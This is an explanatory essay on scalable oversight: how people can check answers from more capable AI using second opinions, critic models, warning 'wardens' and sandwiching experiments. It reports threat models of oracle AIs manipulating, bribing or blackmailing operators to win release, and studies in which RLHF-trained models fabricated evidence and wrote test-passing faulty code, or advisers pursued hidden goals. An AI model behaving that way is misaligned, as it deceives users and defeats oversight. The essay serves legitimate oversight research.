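# Using AI to Check the Answers of a More Capable AI

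## The gap between a question-answering AI and the person who asks

Scalable oversight is research on how people, or weaker AI models, can supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun et al., 2022) describes the problem as supervising systems that may outperform us at most of the skills a task requires. The field developed around training AI models, where developers need sound judgements of a model's output. Anyone who asks an AI system a question they could not have answered alone faces much the same difficulty. They have to decide whether to believe the answer, often without the knowledge needed to judge it.

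The answerer is the AI system whose answer is under review, and the user is the person who asked and must accept or reject the answer. A checking aid is any AI tool that helps the user decide, such as a second model's opinion, a critic that points to a flaw, a debate between two AI systems or a program that checks sources. Such aids are attractive because they can improve as answerers improve. So far the evidence comes mostly from experiments. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight protocols in production.

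In a hypothetical case, a woman with no medical training takes a prescription medicine and wants to add an over-the-counter one. She asks an AI assistant whether she can take the two together. The assistant says she can, explains why in two fluent paragraphs and mentions a clinical guideline, but the combination is dangerous. She doesn't notice the mistake, though a pharmacist would see it at once.

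### Oracle AI

Before chat assistants existed, researchers worried about this kind of situation in discussions of oracles, AI systems that act on the world only by answering questions. The idea began as a safety measure, since an oracle's operators seem to stay in charge by deciding what to do with each answer. But Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) point out in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* that even with perfect containment, "the AI can affect the world through its answers". Drawing on a 2012 paper that Armstrong wrote with Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, they list ways an oracle might use its answers to gain more control: social manipulation, feigned benevolence, blackmail, bribery, and answers that subtly push events towards its release.

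In their formal model, someone has just asked a question, and the oracle picks one of its available outputs. They assume that at least one of these outputs, *e*, leads to the oracle's release, and that release carries the highest possible reward. An oracle that maximises reward and can find *e* will output *e*, whatever the question was.

An oracle with no interest in escape can manipulate people too. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes how an oracle built to give whichever answer is most likely to come true may, with enough freedom of phrasing, choose words that turn the answer into a self-fulfilling prophecy. In a toy market that Armstrong and O'Rourke built, publishing a forecast changes a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the forecast. A company on course for a profit of 6 ends up with 7.8 if the oracle forecasts 6. A forecast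 of 10.5 for the same company would come exactly true, because it would raise the profit to 10.5.

They propose to remove the incentive by hiding some of the answers. With a small probability an "erasure" occurs: no person ever reads the answer, and an automatic system scores it against what later happens. In all other cases the oracle shuts down with zero reward before anyone reads what it wrote. Let *F* be the quantity in question, *o* the oracle's answer, and *I* a variable that equals 1 under erasure and 0 otherwise. The reward is

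R = I × S(F, o)

where *S* is a proper scoring rule, meaning a score such as −(F − o)² whose expected value is highest when *o* equals the expected value of *F*. The oracle then does best by reporting what it expects *F* to be in a world where nobody sees the answer. Their alternative design restricts the oracle to a short list of answers that people already believe to be safe, in the extreme case yes and no (though several such oracles might collude, each supplying a harmless piece of a harmful message).

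Neither design would help the woman with the two medicines much. Under erasure, someone has to test the treatment to score an answer about it. Limiting the channel to yes or no does not make a wrong yes less likely to get through.

A chat assistant resembles an oracle in that much of its effect on the world comes from what people do after reading its answers. The differences mostly leave the user worse off. Many current systems also act, for instance by writing code and asking for access to a person's files. An assistant replies in free text of any length, over many turns, and its answers aren't limited to a vetted list. Developers also train assistants partly on people's approval, through reinforcement learning from human feedback. This is nearly the opposite of the hidden-answer design, where reward never depends on an answer that a person has read.

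Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how approval training affects people's ability to spot wrong answers. People judged the output of two small models before and after training, one answering questions about long passages and the other solving programming problems. They had three minutes for each reading question and ten for each program, which they could run on their own test cases. Training left correctness almost unchanged but raised the false acceptance rate, the share of wrong answers that people accept. On the reading questions, the rate rose from 41.0% to 65.1% under one version of the training signal and from 46.7% to 70.2% under another. On the programming problems, it rose from 29.6% to 47.9%.

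Without being instructed to mislead, these models learned to fabricate more convincing evidence, to argue for a wrong answer without contradicting themselves, and to write faulty programs that still passed the evaluators' own tests. When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead of a proxy for approval, the models misled people far less often. The models had about seven billion parameters and are now old, so the percentages are a poor guide to current assistants, but the incentive they illustrate does not depend on model size.

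### Two views of where the danger begins

The experiment by Wen and colleagues also shows that the capability gap, the answerer's advantage over a particular user at making an answer pass, can grow without any improvement in the answerer's own ability. The models got no better at the task, but they became harder to check.

On a relative view, the danger depends on the gap in ability between the AI and the person who asks. The same wrong answer about the two medicines fools the woman but not her pharmacist. Some researchers now study oversight in these terms. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) reports that Engels and colleagues studied how the probability of successful oversight depends on the capability gap between a model and its overseer. If this view is right, strengthening the user is as good a remedy as weakening the AI, and it makes sense to build tools that help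 users check answers.

The absolute view holds that danger begins at some level of ability past which no user is safe, assisted or not. The oracle model takes this view. In it, some output will manipulate the reader and the system can find that output, whatever the reader's own abilities. Armstrong and O'Rourke adopted this assumption because a design that is safe against an arbitrarily intelligent oracle is also safe against lesser ones, not because they were forecasting such an oracle. They call it unclear how easy it is to manipulate people through answers, and add that weak manipulative oracles already exist, such as news services that feed readers what they already believe. They also mention informal role-plays in which one person played the oracle and tried to persuade another to release it, with a surprisingly high rate of success. But those were people persuading people, in an unknown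 number of selected games, so they hardly establish a threshold.

Research on persuasion offers indirect evidence. In a study summarised by Bocconi University, researchers compared single messages of about 200 words and found that once a model could write a readable, relevant argument of that length, making it larger hardly made it more persuasive. Conversation gives a model more room to persuade. The newsletter Import AI (2026) describes an experiment in which people talked with either an AI or one of 18 professional canvassers, and could then give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Those who talked with the AI donated a larger share of the bonus, by 10.8 percentage points.

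Techdirt's *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans, Including Professional Canvassers And World Championship Debaters* attributes the AI's edge largely to the range of knowledge it could show and how fast it presented it. In a reply included in the article, the psychologist Tom Stafford argues that if the AI persuades by producing facts, then what it can reasonably claim limits what it can persuade anyone of. That favours the relative view, because a checker can examine the evidence the AI relies on. Stafford's reply is weakened by the fact that the models Wen and colleagues studied invented evidence and people believed it, though a competent aid might catch such inventions. Beating canvassers at raising small donations also doesn't show that an AI is irresistible.

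No experiment on present systems can refute the absolute view, because the threshold might lie above all of them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists extra computing power for the overseer and debate between capable systems among the leading ideas for supervising stronger AI, but warns that they might not scale to superhuman systems. Both views can also be right, each over a different range of capability, if the aids work well for years and then stop working.

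### The argument for checking aids

The case for aids takes the relative view and needs five premises. Each has an obvious objection.

1. The gap is what lets wrong answers pass. People also accept mistakes they had the knowledge to catch, because they are tired, hurried or trusting.
2. An aid raises what the user can detect. It may raise only the user's confidence.
3. Developers can upgrade the aid along with the answerer. The same advance might do more for making a falsehood convincing than for exposing it.
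4. The user can use what the aid provides. A warning that the user has no means of assessing is one more claim to take on faith.
5. The aid does not fail or mislead where the answerer does. Models built from similar data by similar methods may share their mistakes, and an aid could itself be dishonest.

If all five premises hold, the user's defences improve as the answerer becomes more capable, but the argument fails if any one of them is false. An aid that gets the pharmacology right does not help the woman with the two medicines if she cannot follow its explanation, and an aid that repeats the answerer's mistake will make her more certain of it.

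The evidence on why people accept wrong answers is mixed. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that people who evaluated AI answers relied heavily on length, formality and the number of citations. This fits the premise that the person asking cannot judge the substance, since such a person has little else to go on. But the evaluators also reported overwhelming mental load, and overloaded people may rely on such cues however much they know about the subject. An aid that gives them more text to read could make the problem worse.

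Direct evidence also supports the worry about confidence. Bowman and colleagues cite 2021 work by Bansal and others, which found that simple explanations from an AI generally led people to trust it too much, and so harmed their joint performance with the AI.

*LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports a more encouraging result. In the study, 120 people each made four decisions in conversation with an AI adviser, such as which candidate to hire or which fund to invest in. In two of the four, the adviser had a hidden goal, such as selling the fund with the high broker fee. Some participants also had a "warden", a second, weaker model that read the conversation and could send them private warnings but could not block anything. The adviser achieved its hidden goal in 65.4% of cases without the warden and 30.4% with it. The warden cut the adviser's success rate by 38 to 45 percentage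 points in three of the tasks, but in hiring the drop was 19 points and not statistically significant.

The weaker model still helped, which suggests that an aid need not be as capable as the answerer, and this matters for the question of upgrades. In simulations where a third model played the user, Wachowiak and colleagues found that even much weaker wardens cut the adviser's success by 21.2 points on average. However, these results cover particular pairs of models and don't show how the protection changes as both improve.

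When the adviser was honest, though, people with a warden made the appropriate choice 8.6 percentage points less often. This drop is a measure of over-reliance, which means doing worse with an aid than without it because you follow it when it is wrong. In the hiring task, the warden too often mistook a discussion of the candidates' trade-offs for an attempt to steer the choice. In the investment task, it presented an honest adviser's interest in the best expected return as possible manipulation. Not all of the drop represents harm. Some people who refused an honest coding assistant access to a folder offered to paste in the relevant text instead, which is probably what a careful person should do.

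### Two tests for an aid

The gap is held if the false acceptance rate does not rise when developers upgrade both the answerer and the aid. Write *f(A, C)* for the share of answerer *A*'s wrong answers that users accept with the help of aid *C*. With a stronger answerer *A′* and a stronger aid *C′*, the condition is

f(A′, C′) ≤ f(A, C)

The rate counts only wrong answers, so it can rise even as users accept fewer mistakes overall. Suppose the old answerer errs on 20 questions in 100 and users accept 30% of the errors, so 6 mistakes get through. The new one errs on 5 and users accept 60% of those, so only 3 get through, although users are now twice as likely to accept any given wrong answer. The total may be the better guide for ordinary error, but the 60% matters more if the answerer misleads on purpose, since such a system would choose when to be wrong.

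A fair comparison also requires comparable mistakes. A better answerer stops making the easy ones, and those that remain may be harder to spot for reasons unrelated to persuasion. Wen and colleagues therefore computed the false acceptance rate only on questions that both versions of the model had got wrong. The rate also means little without a count of the right answers that users reject, because an aid that warned against every answer would reduce false acceptance to zero among users who obeyed it, but would also make the answerer useless to them.

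A low false acceptance rate doesn't show what protects users from wrong answers. If the rate depends entirely on the aid being right and honest, users have merely moved their trust from the answering AI to the aid. Researchers can test this by giving users an aid that makes mistakes, or one instructed to lie, and counting how many wrong answers users accept. If users accept whatever the aid endorses, only the aid's reliability protects them.

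Suppose the woman asks a second assistant about her two medicines and it replies that the combination is dangerous. She is safer if it is right, but she can't judge its answer any better than she could judge the first assistant's. Suppose instead that an aid points her to a sentence naming the other medicine in the leaflet inside the box. She can read that sentence herself, so she would notice if the aid had raised a false alarm. She still relies on the leaflet, and she depends on the aid, though less than before, because it could fail to point out a passage that matters.

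The gap can stay the same even if people have only shifted their trust from the answering AI to the aid that checks it. People who defer to an excellent aid would have a low and steady false acceptance rate until the aid failed. Whether relying on the aid this way is acceptable depends on how it might fail. People routinely defer to pharmacists, but pharmacists are trained, licensed and liable for their mistakes.

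### Sandwiching

Both tests require someone who knows which answers are wrong and doesn't tell the user. In *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra (2021) proposed a way to arrange this, called "sandwiching". Researchers pick a task at which a model is better than one group of people and worse than another. One of Cotra's examples was health advice, where the language model GPT-3 seemed able to do better than strangers on Reddit or Facebook, but not better than every human adviser. The less capable group then tries to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts, who only score the result at the end. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies this design to software development and measures a method by how close supervision by non-experts comes to supervision by experts.

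Bowman and colleagues ran an early, simplified version that used known correct answers in place of the experts. Participants answered multiple-choice questions from two collections. MMLU consists largely of practice questions for school, university and professional exams. QuALITY asks about stories of about 5,000 words, and a five-minute limit kept participants from reading them in full. Each participant answered 100 questions while chatting freely with a 52-billion-parameter assistant, which they knew to be unreliable, and a different 100 without it.

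| Share of correct answers | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone, plain prompt | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Person with assistant | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Four people with assistant, confidence-weighted vote | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts, published estimates | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People working with the assistant scored higher than people or the assistant alone, beating the assistant's best result by about ten points. Their methods explain part of this improvement. They reset the conversation when they suspected the assistant of defending an earlier mistake, asked about each option in a separate true-or-false question, and looked for inconsistencies. For the stories, they asked for a quotation and searched the text for it. People's gain over working alone was larger on the stories, at 28 points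 compared with 18. One likely reason is that they could check the assistant's answers against the text, though the time limit also made the assistant's help more useful.

The experiment was small, with five people on each task. Bowman and colleagues left one of the five out of each task's results because that person alone outscored the assistant (84% on MMLU and 89% on QuALITY). The experiment's design calls for participants who are less capable than the assistant, but the exclusion also removes the people it was least likely to help. Participants saw the correct answer after every question, which a real user never does, so they could learn which of their methods worked.

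Participants were slightly overconfident when they used the assistant. On MMLU, their confidence averaged 54% without it, a little below their accuracy, and 80% with it, a little above. Even when the group's vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time. Participants sometimes accepted false claims because the assistant sounded sure and they, like the woman with the medicines, knew too little to object.

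The study shows that people can use an unreliable model to reach better answers than the model gives when asked directly. It does not settle whether AI aids can keep the gap between the answerer and the person from widening as models become more capable. The same assistant served as both answerer and aid, and the study did not test a stronger pair for comparison. The assistant was also not told to mislead.

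In later, more structured versions of the exchange, a judge, who may be a person or a weaker model, gives the final verdict. In a debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before the judge. Researchers usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single AI argues for one answer, right or wrong. The comparison is needed to show what the opposing side adds, because a judge may learn something from any capable AI that argues a case. Models are much cheaper judges than people, but doubtful substitutes for them. The hidden-goal advisers that Wachowiak and colleagues tested succeeded with people 65.4% of the time and with simulated users 34.7% of the time, although the simulations covered fourteen scenarios and the human study only four.

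Sandwiching stops being possible once a model outperforms every expert, because no one can then score the results. Cotra expected that methods that had worked in several domains, for people at several skill levels, would probably keep working as models went from slightly below the best humans to slightly above them. That extrapolation is reasonable on the relative view, but someone who believes in an absolute threshold would want a reason to think the threshold doesn't lie in that range.

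## Second opinions from another model

A second opinion is another model's own answer or verdict, which comes without grounds for the user to check. The woman with the two medicines gets one when she puts her question to another assistant and it also tells her that she can take them together. No other checking aid takes so little effort, because she only has to compare two conclusions. (An aid that shows her evidence instead of a verdict asks more of her, but leaves her less dependent on it.)

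People already use second opinions at work. *Business leaders are using AI to cross-check AI outputs* (Woollacott, 2026) reports on a survey by the research company GWI, which found UK business leaders using one AI to fact-check another. AI is an everyday tool for 81% of them, and 56% have based a major decision on something an AI told them, only to learn afterwards that it was false or misleading. The survey covers only business leaders, so it can't show how common the habit is among people who ask AI about their medicines. Databox, a software vendor, concluded from its own survey that most of what business users call verifying AI output is not verification. Vendors have an interest in such findings, but if this one is roughly right, people who say they check AI output may be doing very little checking.

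The protection a second opinion gives depends on the second model's error rate and its error correlation with the answerer. Error correlation is how much more often the two models are wrong about the same things than would happen by chance, given their separate error rates.

### When both models accept a false claim

Suppose someone asks both models whether each claim in a large set of false claims is true. For each claim, let *E1* equal 1 if the answerer accepts it and 0 if it rejects it, and define *E2* the same way for the second model. The averages of *E1* and *E2* are the two models' error rates, *p1* and *p2*. The product *E1* × *E2* equals 1 only when both models accept the claim, so its average is the share of false claims that both accept. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) calls this share false agreement, or FA.

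The covariance of *E1* and *E2* is the average of their product minus the product of their averages, which is FA − p1·p2. The error correlation *ρ* is that covariance divided by the two standard deviations. For a quantity that equals 1 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, the standard deviation is √(p(1−p)). Rearranging gives

FA = p1·p2 + ρ·√(p1(1−p1)·p2(1−p2))

The term p1·p2 is the overlap expected by chance if the two models' errors were unrelated, and the rest comes from the correlation between their errors. FA cannot exceed the smaller of the two error rates, because the models cannot share more errors than the more accurate one makes.

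Suppose one model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims and the other accepts 50. If their errors are independent, they have 0.10 × 0.05 × 1,000 = 5 errors in common. With a correlation of 0.25, they have about 21 in common. At about 0.69, the highest correlation these error rates allow, the first model accepts all 50 of the false claims that the second accepts. The table shows how many errors a second opinion catches in each case, depending on which model is the answerer.

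| Error correlation | False claims both accept | Caught if the answerer made 100 errors | Caught if the answerer made 50 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 95 | 45 |
| 0.25 | about 21 | about 79 | about 29 |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 50 | 50 | 0 |

A user who accepts only the claims that both models endorse lets through very few false ones if the models' errors are independent. At a correlation of 0.25, four times as many false claims get through as with independent errors, though still only about a fifth as many as the weaker model would let through alone. At the maximum correlation, asking both models is no better than asking the more accurate one. If the more accurate model is the one that gave the answer, which is the most important case for users of a very capable system, the second opinion then catches no errors, though the user may still feel safer for having asked.

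A low correlation between the two models' errors is not enough if the second model accepts too many false claims. If the user replaces the second model, which accepted 50 false claims, with one that accepts 250 but whose errors are independent of the answerer's, more false claims get past both models. Of the 100 that the answerer accepts, the new model would also accept 25, while the more accurate but correlated model accepted 21.

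The formula also doesn't account for true claims that the models reject. If each model wrongly rejects 10% of true claims, independently of the other, a user who accepts only claims that both models accept will reject 19% of true ones. And when the models disagree, a user without the relevant knowledge can't tell which is wrong. The woman with the medicines could take the safe option and ask a pharmacist, but many questions have no safe option.

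### How much models' mistakes overlap

Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* gives an everyday example of a shared error. The UK fact-checking charity put the same questions to several leading chatbots every day for ten weeks, and its staff marked the answers to 22 of the questions. When rules differed between the UK's four nations, several chatbots gave one nation's rules as if they applied in all four. Someone in Scotland who compared two such answers could find that they agreed on a rule that doesn't apply there.

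*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they had both got wrong. This matters to a user comparing answers, because two different wrong answers would at least warn the user of a problem. Across 71 models and 14,042 questions from Helm, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs picked the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choice among the three wrong options. Across 349 models and 12,032 questions from a leaderboard run by the AI platform Hugging Face, where most questions had ten options, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

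Two models can easily choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice would predict, since some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a shared mistake is no less risky for the user because the wrong option was plausible.

Part of the overlap comes from shared origins. On the Hugging Face data, two models from the same developer picked the same wrong option about 7 percentage points more often than other pairs, and a shared base architecture added nearly 8 points. On Helm, a shared developer added only about 2 points, but two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average picked the same wrong option about 13 points more often than two average models. A user also can't always tell which models are related. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both missed, and Kim and colleagues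 knew of no publicly stated relationship between them.

They also graded the other models against one model's answers instead of the answer key. This overrated weaker models, because the grading model gave them credit for wrong answers that it shared. It underrated stronger models, because the grading model marked their right answers wrong wherever it had erred. So when a weaker model disputes a more capable model's answer, the weaker model may well be the one that is wrong.

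The link between accuracy and shared error is a worry for anyone who hopes that second opinions will improve along with answerers. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, examined it directly. Two accurate models agree often simply because both are right, so they used a measure of similarity that removes this effect:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

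Observed agreement is the probability that the two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from the probabilities it assigns. Chance agreement is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and higher values mean their mistakes are more similar.

Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. On two collections of hard questions, similarity was higher among the more capable models. Question difficulty explained little of this trend, which was stronger among instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests. The models are now old, and the study compared models of similar accuracy, so it provides little evidence about a weak model checking a strong one.

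The example of the 1,000 false claims shows what such a trend could mean for users. Suppose both models improve until they make half as many errors, so that the answerer accepts 50 false claims instead of 100 and the second model accepts 25 instead of 50. If the correlation stays at 0.25, they share about 10 errors, so about half as many false claims get past the user as before. The second model endorses 20% of the answerer's mistakes, compared with 21% earlier. If the correlation rises to 0.5, they share about 18 errors, slightly fewer than before, but the second model now endorses 37% of the answerer's mistakes. Nobody has measured a rise of exactly this size. The calculation shows only that improving both models does not guarantee a better check.

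If the second model is shown the first one's answer, as probably happens often, it may also be too lenient when the two models tend to make similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark free-text answers from 39 others as right or wrong, without an answer key. Qwen2.5-72B approved 71% of the answers from its much smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. Yet the Llama model was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%). All nine models gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

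### Choosing a model from a different developer

The obvious response is to get the second opinion from an unrelated model. Gorbett and colleagues tested this with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download. The models came from five families and had between 1.7 billion and 405 billion parameters. Each model judged whether claims from five datasets were true or false. The datasets covered simple facts, common misconceptions, questions about passages, inferences from one sentence to another, and film reviews.

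The researchers measured each model's verdict in two ways. They asked the model whether the claim was true and recorded the probability it gave to "Yes". They also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, on the model's internal activations to separate true claims from false ones. They report the comparison between families for two types of probe, mass-mean and logistic.

With mass-mean probes, the average error correlation was 0.36 for two models of the same family and 0.26 for models of different families. False agreement was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9% of false claims compared with 9.8%. With logistic probes, the correlation was also lower across families, at 0.35 compared with 0.42, but false agreement was slightly higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

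The formula explains why the benefit was so small. Some of the models that appeared only in cross-family pairs were less accurate than average, which raised p1·p2. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the three families that had more than one model. With mass-mean probes, the part of false agreement due to correlation fell from 4.9% to 3.8% of false claims, but p1·p2 contributed about another 5% in both cases, which no choice of family could remove. With logistic probes, total false agreement did not change. False agreement ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they belonged to the same family.

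This result probably understates the value of an unrelated model when both models are accurate. As error rates fall, p1·p2 shrinks faster than the correlation term, so correlation accounts for a larger share of the errors both models make. With error rates of 10% and 5%, as in the earlier example, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 would cut shared errors from about 29 per 1,000 false claims to 22. That is a reduction of nearly a quarter, compared with less than a tenth in the mass-mean data.

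Accurate models from different developers may not have less correlated errors than models from the same developer. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured these correlations among nine models from seven families, using questions about whether one sentence follows from another. Pairs within a family had correlations of about 0.44, and pairs from different families averaged 0.39. The three most correlated pairs all came from different families: Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Gemini 2.5 Pro (0.60), GPT-4o with Claude Sonnet 4.5 (0.59), and Mistral Large 3 with DeepSeek-V3 (0.56). A user looking for an independent second opinion could easily have chosen one of those pairs.

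*SynthAVE* (2026), which studied product labelling for online shops, found a wider difference, with a correlation of 0.53 within model families and 0.34 across them. Its panel had 21 combinations of model and prompt, and changing the prompt helped little compared with changing the family. So asking a model from the same family as the one that answered, or asking the same model in different words, is likely to be a poor check. Using another developer's model helps somewhat, though how much depends on the task. The user may also have to accept a less capable model to get an unrelated one.

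### Asking more than two models

If two models make too many of the same mistakes, a user might ask several models and go with the majority. The classical argument for this is Condorcet's jury theorem of 1785. If every voter is right more often than not and the voters err independently, the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

Kohli measured how far panels of models fall short of this ideal. If *k* votes have an average error correlation of *φ*, their average varies as much as that of a smaller number of independent votes:

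n = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

For Kohli's nine models, with an average correlation of 0.39, this gives 2.2 votes. Adding more models with the same correlation would never raise the total above 1/φ, or about 2.6. By the same formula, a single second opinion adds 0.44 of a vote to the answering model's one vote.

To measure the effect on accuracy, Kohli ran the nine models on 1,000 items from each of three collections, counting the majority answer of 100 human annotators as correct. On the main collection, the panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time. A simulation that gave each model its real error pattern, but made the errors independent, predicted about 94%. The best single model scored 71.8% on that collection and beat the panel on the other two, 84.2% to 77.7% and 91.2% to 88.7%. Statistical methods that give better models more weight recovered at most 11% of the shortfall. Asking the models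 to reason step by step before answering made their errors slightly more correlated.

Users can't simply follow the best model, because they would need a set of questions with known answers to identify it. The annotators disagreed about many of these items, so some of the "errors" may be defensible readings. But even on items where at least 80% of the annotators agreed, the panel was worth only 2.7 votes. It was worth 2.0 on a separate test with fixed right answers, in which the models picked the better of two responses.

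The models' answers were still more likely to be right when they all agreed. On the main collection, the nine models were unanimous about 319 items and right on 90.9% of those, compared with 63.1% of the rest. Unanimity should therefore raise a user's confidence, but by far less than it would if the models' errors were independent. In that case, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%.

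Other panels have done slightly better. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimates that ten open-weight models were worth 3.5 independent votes, with an average correlation of 0.21. Changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not remove the shared errors. The 21 combinations in *SynthAVE* were worth about 2.6 votes, but that panel did outperform every individual member. Whether a panel beats its best member seems to depend on the task and on how much better that member is than the others. In all three studies, the panel was worth fewer than four votes, whatever its size.

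### Exposing shared errors without an answer key

Everything described so far requires someone to know which claims are false. Users don't know this, and neither do companies that monitor answers to new questions. Gorbett and colleagues partly solved this problem by using pairs of claims of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". Anyone can tell that a model that accepts both claims is wrong about one of them, without doing the arithmetic. If two models each accept both claims, they must share an error.

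Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in 10 of them. In 6 of those 10, both models also accept the true claim. These contradictions reveal 6 shared errors, so the rate of false agreement must be at least 6%. In the other 4, at least one model accepts the false claim and rejects the true one. Because that model is consistent, it looks just like a model that got the pair right.

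With the models' ordinary yes-or-no verdicts, the method exposed between 71% and 98% of the false agreement, depending on the dataset. These figures were inflated because the models tended to say yes to everything and so often contradicted themselves. After a correction for that habit, the range was 30% to 78%. For the probes, it was 5% to 77%. A model that has learned to answer opposite questions consistently will produce few contradictions, however often it is wrong, so the method is weakest for the models that people would most like to use.

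Gorbett and colleagues could form such pairs on four datasets. On three of them, after correcting for the models' tendency to say yes, they estimate that between 8% and 37% of what two models both accepted was false. The contradictions alone could prove only 2% to 11% false. On simple factual statements, such as comparisons of numbers, the false share was below 3%. The models gave single-word verdicts on prepared claims with their step-by-step reasoning switched off, so the percentages don't carry over to a current assistant answering at length. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may be more correlated when one model judges text that another has written.

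A user can try a rough version of this. The woman with the medicines could ask each assistant, in separate conversations, whether the two are safe together and whether they are unsafe together. If an assistant says yes to both, she can't trust it on this question. If both assistants consistently answer "safe", she learns much less, since they may share the same mistaken belief. She also has to word the claims as exact opposites, because "safe for most people" and "dangerous for some people" can both be true.

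Developers can also examine a model's activations, which users of a chat assistant can't access. Gorbett and colleagues used activations to try to pick out the false claims among those that two models had both accepted. A detector that used both models did no better than one that used only the better of the two. A more accurate truth probe worked best in these tests. It ranked a randomly chosen false claim as more suspect than a randomly chosen true one about 90% of the time, compared with about 83% for the detector built to find false agreement.

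### What people do with a second opinion

The calculations assume that the user accepts an answer if and only if both models endorse it. Real people weigh the two opinions against each other and against their own judgement. *Does More Advice Help?* (Lu, Wang and Yin, 2024) studied this in three experiments on a crowdwork site. The AI was a small text classifier that could not explain or argue, so the results are best read as evidence about earlier systems, not current assistants.

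Participants decided whether each of 20 film reviews was positive or negative. They saw the AI's prediction for each review, which was right for 15 of them. In the first experiment, with 428 people, some also saw the verdict of another crowdworker who had judged the review without seeing the prediction. Lu and colleagues chose these workers so that their verdicts matched the AI's about 77%, 51% or 30% of the time.

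People who saw a second opinion accepted fewer of the AI's wrong predictions but also rejected more of its right ones. Both effects were clearest when the second opinion often contradicted the AI. Overall accuracy did not change significantly, partly because the AI made three right predictions for every wrong one. To keep accuracy level, the rate of accepting wrong predictions had to fall three times as much as the rate of rejecting right ones rose. People also took longer to decide and felt more confident in their correct decisions.

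In the second experiment, some of the 516 participants heard that the second opinions came from other people, and others heard that they came from another AI model. The label made no real difference, but the content of the opinion and how often it disagreed with the AI mattered. This suggests people may not discount a second opinion merely because it comes from a machine, although a one-word verdict labeled as coming from an AI is a weak substitute for a fluent assistant.

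In the third experiment, with 336 people, some participants saw a second opinion only if they asked for it. Lu and colleagues hoped that people would ask mainly when the AI was wrong, and so avoid being led to reject its right answers. Among everyone who had the option, the results resembled those of the earlier experiments, except that decisions did not take longer. Those who asked at least once accepted fewer wrong predictions than matched participants who never saw a second opinion, without rejecting more right ones, but only where the second opinions usually agreed with the AI. This result is promising but not firm, because people who choose to ask may differ from those who don't in ways that the matching missed.

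Wachowiak and colleagues tested private warnings with more recent systems and found a similar trade-off. The warnings included some information about what the adviser was doing, so they gave users more information than a verdict alone.

Film reviews are also an unusually easy test. Anyone can reread the review and decide who is right, so a disagreement sends participants back to evidence they understand. The woman with the medicines has no comparable evidence to check. An optional second opinion helps only if something prompts her to ask for it, and two fluent paragraphs that mentioned a guideline gave her no reason to. The most a bare verdict from the second assistant can do is make her stop and ask someone, which she probably will if it contradicts the first.

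## Critics that point out flaws in an answer

Unlike a second opinion, a critique names a specific flaw in an answer, so the user knows what to check. If a critic tells the woman with the two medicines that the guideline the first assistant mentioned covers a different medicine, she can look up the guideline and see for herself, even if she distrusts the critic.

When a person confirms a flaw that a critic has pointed out, she has a reason to reject the answer. But a critic that finds no flaw gives her nothing to confirm. If she concludes from this that the answer is right, she is relying on the critic's competence and honesty, as she would with a second opinion.

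### Recognising a flaw and finding one

The case for critics rests on the assumption that a flaw is easier to recognise, once pointed out, than to find. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, illustrate this with simple artificial tasks. In one, a model adds 505,579 and 900,050 and gets 1,505,629. The critique is that the hundred-thousands digit should be 4. A person can confirm this by checking one column, without redoing the whole sum.

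The assumption fails when judging the criticism takes as much knowledge as finding the flaw. Saunders and colleagues give the example of a critic objecting that the economics of a plan to solve climate change are wrong. Assessing that objection could require predicting the climate, so the user is no better off. The woman would have the same trouble if a critic said one of her medicines slows the breakdown of the other. The criticism is specific, but she has no way to tell whether it is true.

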